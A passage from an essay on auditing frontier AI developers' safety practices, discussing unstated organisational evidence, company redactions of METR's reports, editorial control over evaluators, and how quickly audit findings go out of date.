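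On the most important organisational questions, however, developers often make no claim. A safety framework is unlikely to state that engineers are unafraid of their managers, or that safety warnings always take priority over promises to customers. Best practice doesn't settle these questions either. Even the nuclear power industry, after decades of surveys, has no agreed score for a healthy safety culture. The auditor therefore has to look for evidence on questions the company did not raise, as Cotra recommends. Diane Vaughan did this in her study of the Challenger launch, and learned much more than she would have by checking whether NASA had filled in its waivers correctly.

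Cotra's approach is also difficult to apply to organisational evidence. Researchers can publish test results for others to reanalyse, but an auditor who published interview transcripts would expose the employees interviewed. Readers would also struggle to interpret some of what the auditor could publish, such as a finding that engineers waited nine days for a reply to a warning. Without a standard for response times, the best way to judge that figure would be to compare it with those at other developers, but METR tried to avoid inviting such comparisons in its report on four companies.

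Auditors could start by publishing a few figures that reveal neither trade secrets nor sources. These might include how long it takes to answer a warning, how many objections changed a release, and what share of the computing power it requested the safety team received. If several developers published such figures for a few years, auditors could use them to decide what to expect from a well-run developer. But developers would also learn to improve the figures without improving anything else, for instance by sending quick but empty replies, so auditors would still have to trace some cases.

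### What redaction takes away

A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove information from an auditor's published report. A redaction does more harm when the report's conclusion depends on the removed evidence.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is a mild case of withholding material from a published report. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published version left out: some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. He said none of the omitted material had affected METR's conclusions. Readers had to trust him on that point, but the published evidence still supported the main argument.

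When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, it could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing which parts it could discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

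METR said in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German, that the report fails to achieve transparency about evidence, the aim Cotra had set out six weeks earlier. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the decision in a statement published by ETV Bharat. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still assessing the pros and cons. He also promised a report with Anthropic's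 own analysis within weeks.

The argument is reasonable for this subject, because the best evidence on why research has sped up is bound to include the methods that sped it up. Even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide would have wanted to remove much of that evidence. The redactions therefore do not show that Anthropic was hiding anything of that kind, especially since it let METR publish the main conclusion.

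Readers still lost more than they would have if the evidence had been simple, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic removed. According to an Associated Press story carried by NewsBreak, members of METR's team also disagreed with each other. An outside statistician who saw the data might have reached a different estimate. Without the data, readers cannot judge which experts were right. thezvi notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part of the assessment in which METR said it had little confidence.

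McCandlish's defence would apply to much less of an organisational audit. A competitor could not train a better model by learning that a vice-president had overruled the safety lead, or that a warning had gone unanswered for three weeks. But such details could hurt the company's reputation, so managers may be tempted to call them confidential. An audit contract could prevent this by listing the acceptable grounds for redaction and requiring the company to name one for each passage it removes.

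More people could also read the full text. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a summary. Giving the board access matters most when the findings concern the executives themselves. thezvi goes further and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. A second evaluator could also read the unredacted version under the same confidentiality rules and state publicly whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The public still could not judge the evidence, but it would no longer depend on a single organisation.

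### Who controls the wording

A company with editorial control can go beyond protecting confidential facts and ask an auditor to soften a sentence, move a criticism to an appendix or drop a conclusion.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control in private talks over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced terms under which METR needs no approval to publish.

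Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports. The two people were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how well they knew each side's position. But Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a contract defines confidential information broadly enough, such a restriction can have almost the same effect as a right to approve the report.

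Evaluators also restrain themselves. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They told readers that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by those conclusions. But they admitted that they worried about deterring developers, and this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

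METR made a similar admission about its report on AI agents at four developers. It said that concern for its relationships with the companies had affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It stood by that report's claims too.

METR deserves credit for saying this, since few auditors in any industry would. Readers can now expect some bias in the companies' favour, but they can't tell how much, because they can't see the redactions METR let pass or the sentences it rewrote. A change of tone may matter little in a report on what AI agents can do, because the test results stay the same. Findings about an organisation depend more on wording. "Managers took nine days to answer the warning" and "managers answered the warning after careful review" could describe the same event, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions.

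A company should still see a draft, because outsiders make factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving it a structured opportunity to correct them without letting it influence the conclusions. An auditor could let readers check this by publishing the company's comments with the report and listing every substantive change made in response. The US Government Accountability Office routinely prints agencies' comments in its reports. Confidential comments would also need redacting, but readers could still see whether the company had corrected a date or argued against a criticism.

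### How long a judgement stays valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a review between the periodic ones, and software would continuously check whatever changes fastest, such as the settings of a deployed model.

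METR's report on four developers states the four weeks it covers. METR expected the danger it described to grow substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the process late in the year. Much of the period in which a judgement is useful can pass before it is published. METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports appeared roughly two to three months after the reports.

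Suppose that a finding depends on n conditions, such as who leads the safety team and which rules apply to internal models, and that each has a probability c of changing in any given week. If the changes are independent, the chance that every condition still holds after t weeks is

(1 − c)^(nt).

If a finding depends on five conditions, and each has a 2% chance of changing per week, the chance that none has changed is about 67% after four weeks and 30% after twelve. These numbers are invented and assume that the conditions change independently. Real changes tend to come together, because a reorganisation may replace a manager and the rules on the same day. A finding can still be true after a condition changes, since a new safety lead may have just as much authority as the old one, but somebody has to check.

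An auditor can make a finding last longer by separating what happened from what it implies about the present. None of the eight late objections at the hypothetical developer delayed a launch, and that will always be true, but the inference that a late objection would fail today could become outdated as soon as the company appoints a new committee. Readers should be able to see which they are relying on.

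Some changes that could undermine a finding would not appear on an organisation chart. If an auditor had surveyed OpenAI's safety staff in September 2026 and found them willing to talk to outsiders, the dismissals of 1 October would have cast doubt on that result, even if most of the teams and written rules had stayed the same. The conditions attached to a finding therefore need to include events that could frighten staff, as well as new models and policy changes.

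Companies sometimes try to extend a judgement into the future. According to METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk assessment, Anthropic argued that the assessment also covered later models within a specified scope. This avoids a full reassessment for every minor update, and it can work when the scope is precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model falls within it. An organisational finding could also have a scope. It might apply as long as the same committee approved releases under the same rules, and lapse if the company started letting AI agents approve some releases.

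Somebody also has to notice when a condition fails. METR's embedded team at Anthropic might hear about a reorganisation on the day it happened. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and Transluce will spend six weeks there. After they leave, they may learn of such a change only from the news. Their contracts could require OpenAI to tell them about specified changes for a year afterwards, and allow them to mark the published report as out of date without asking permission.
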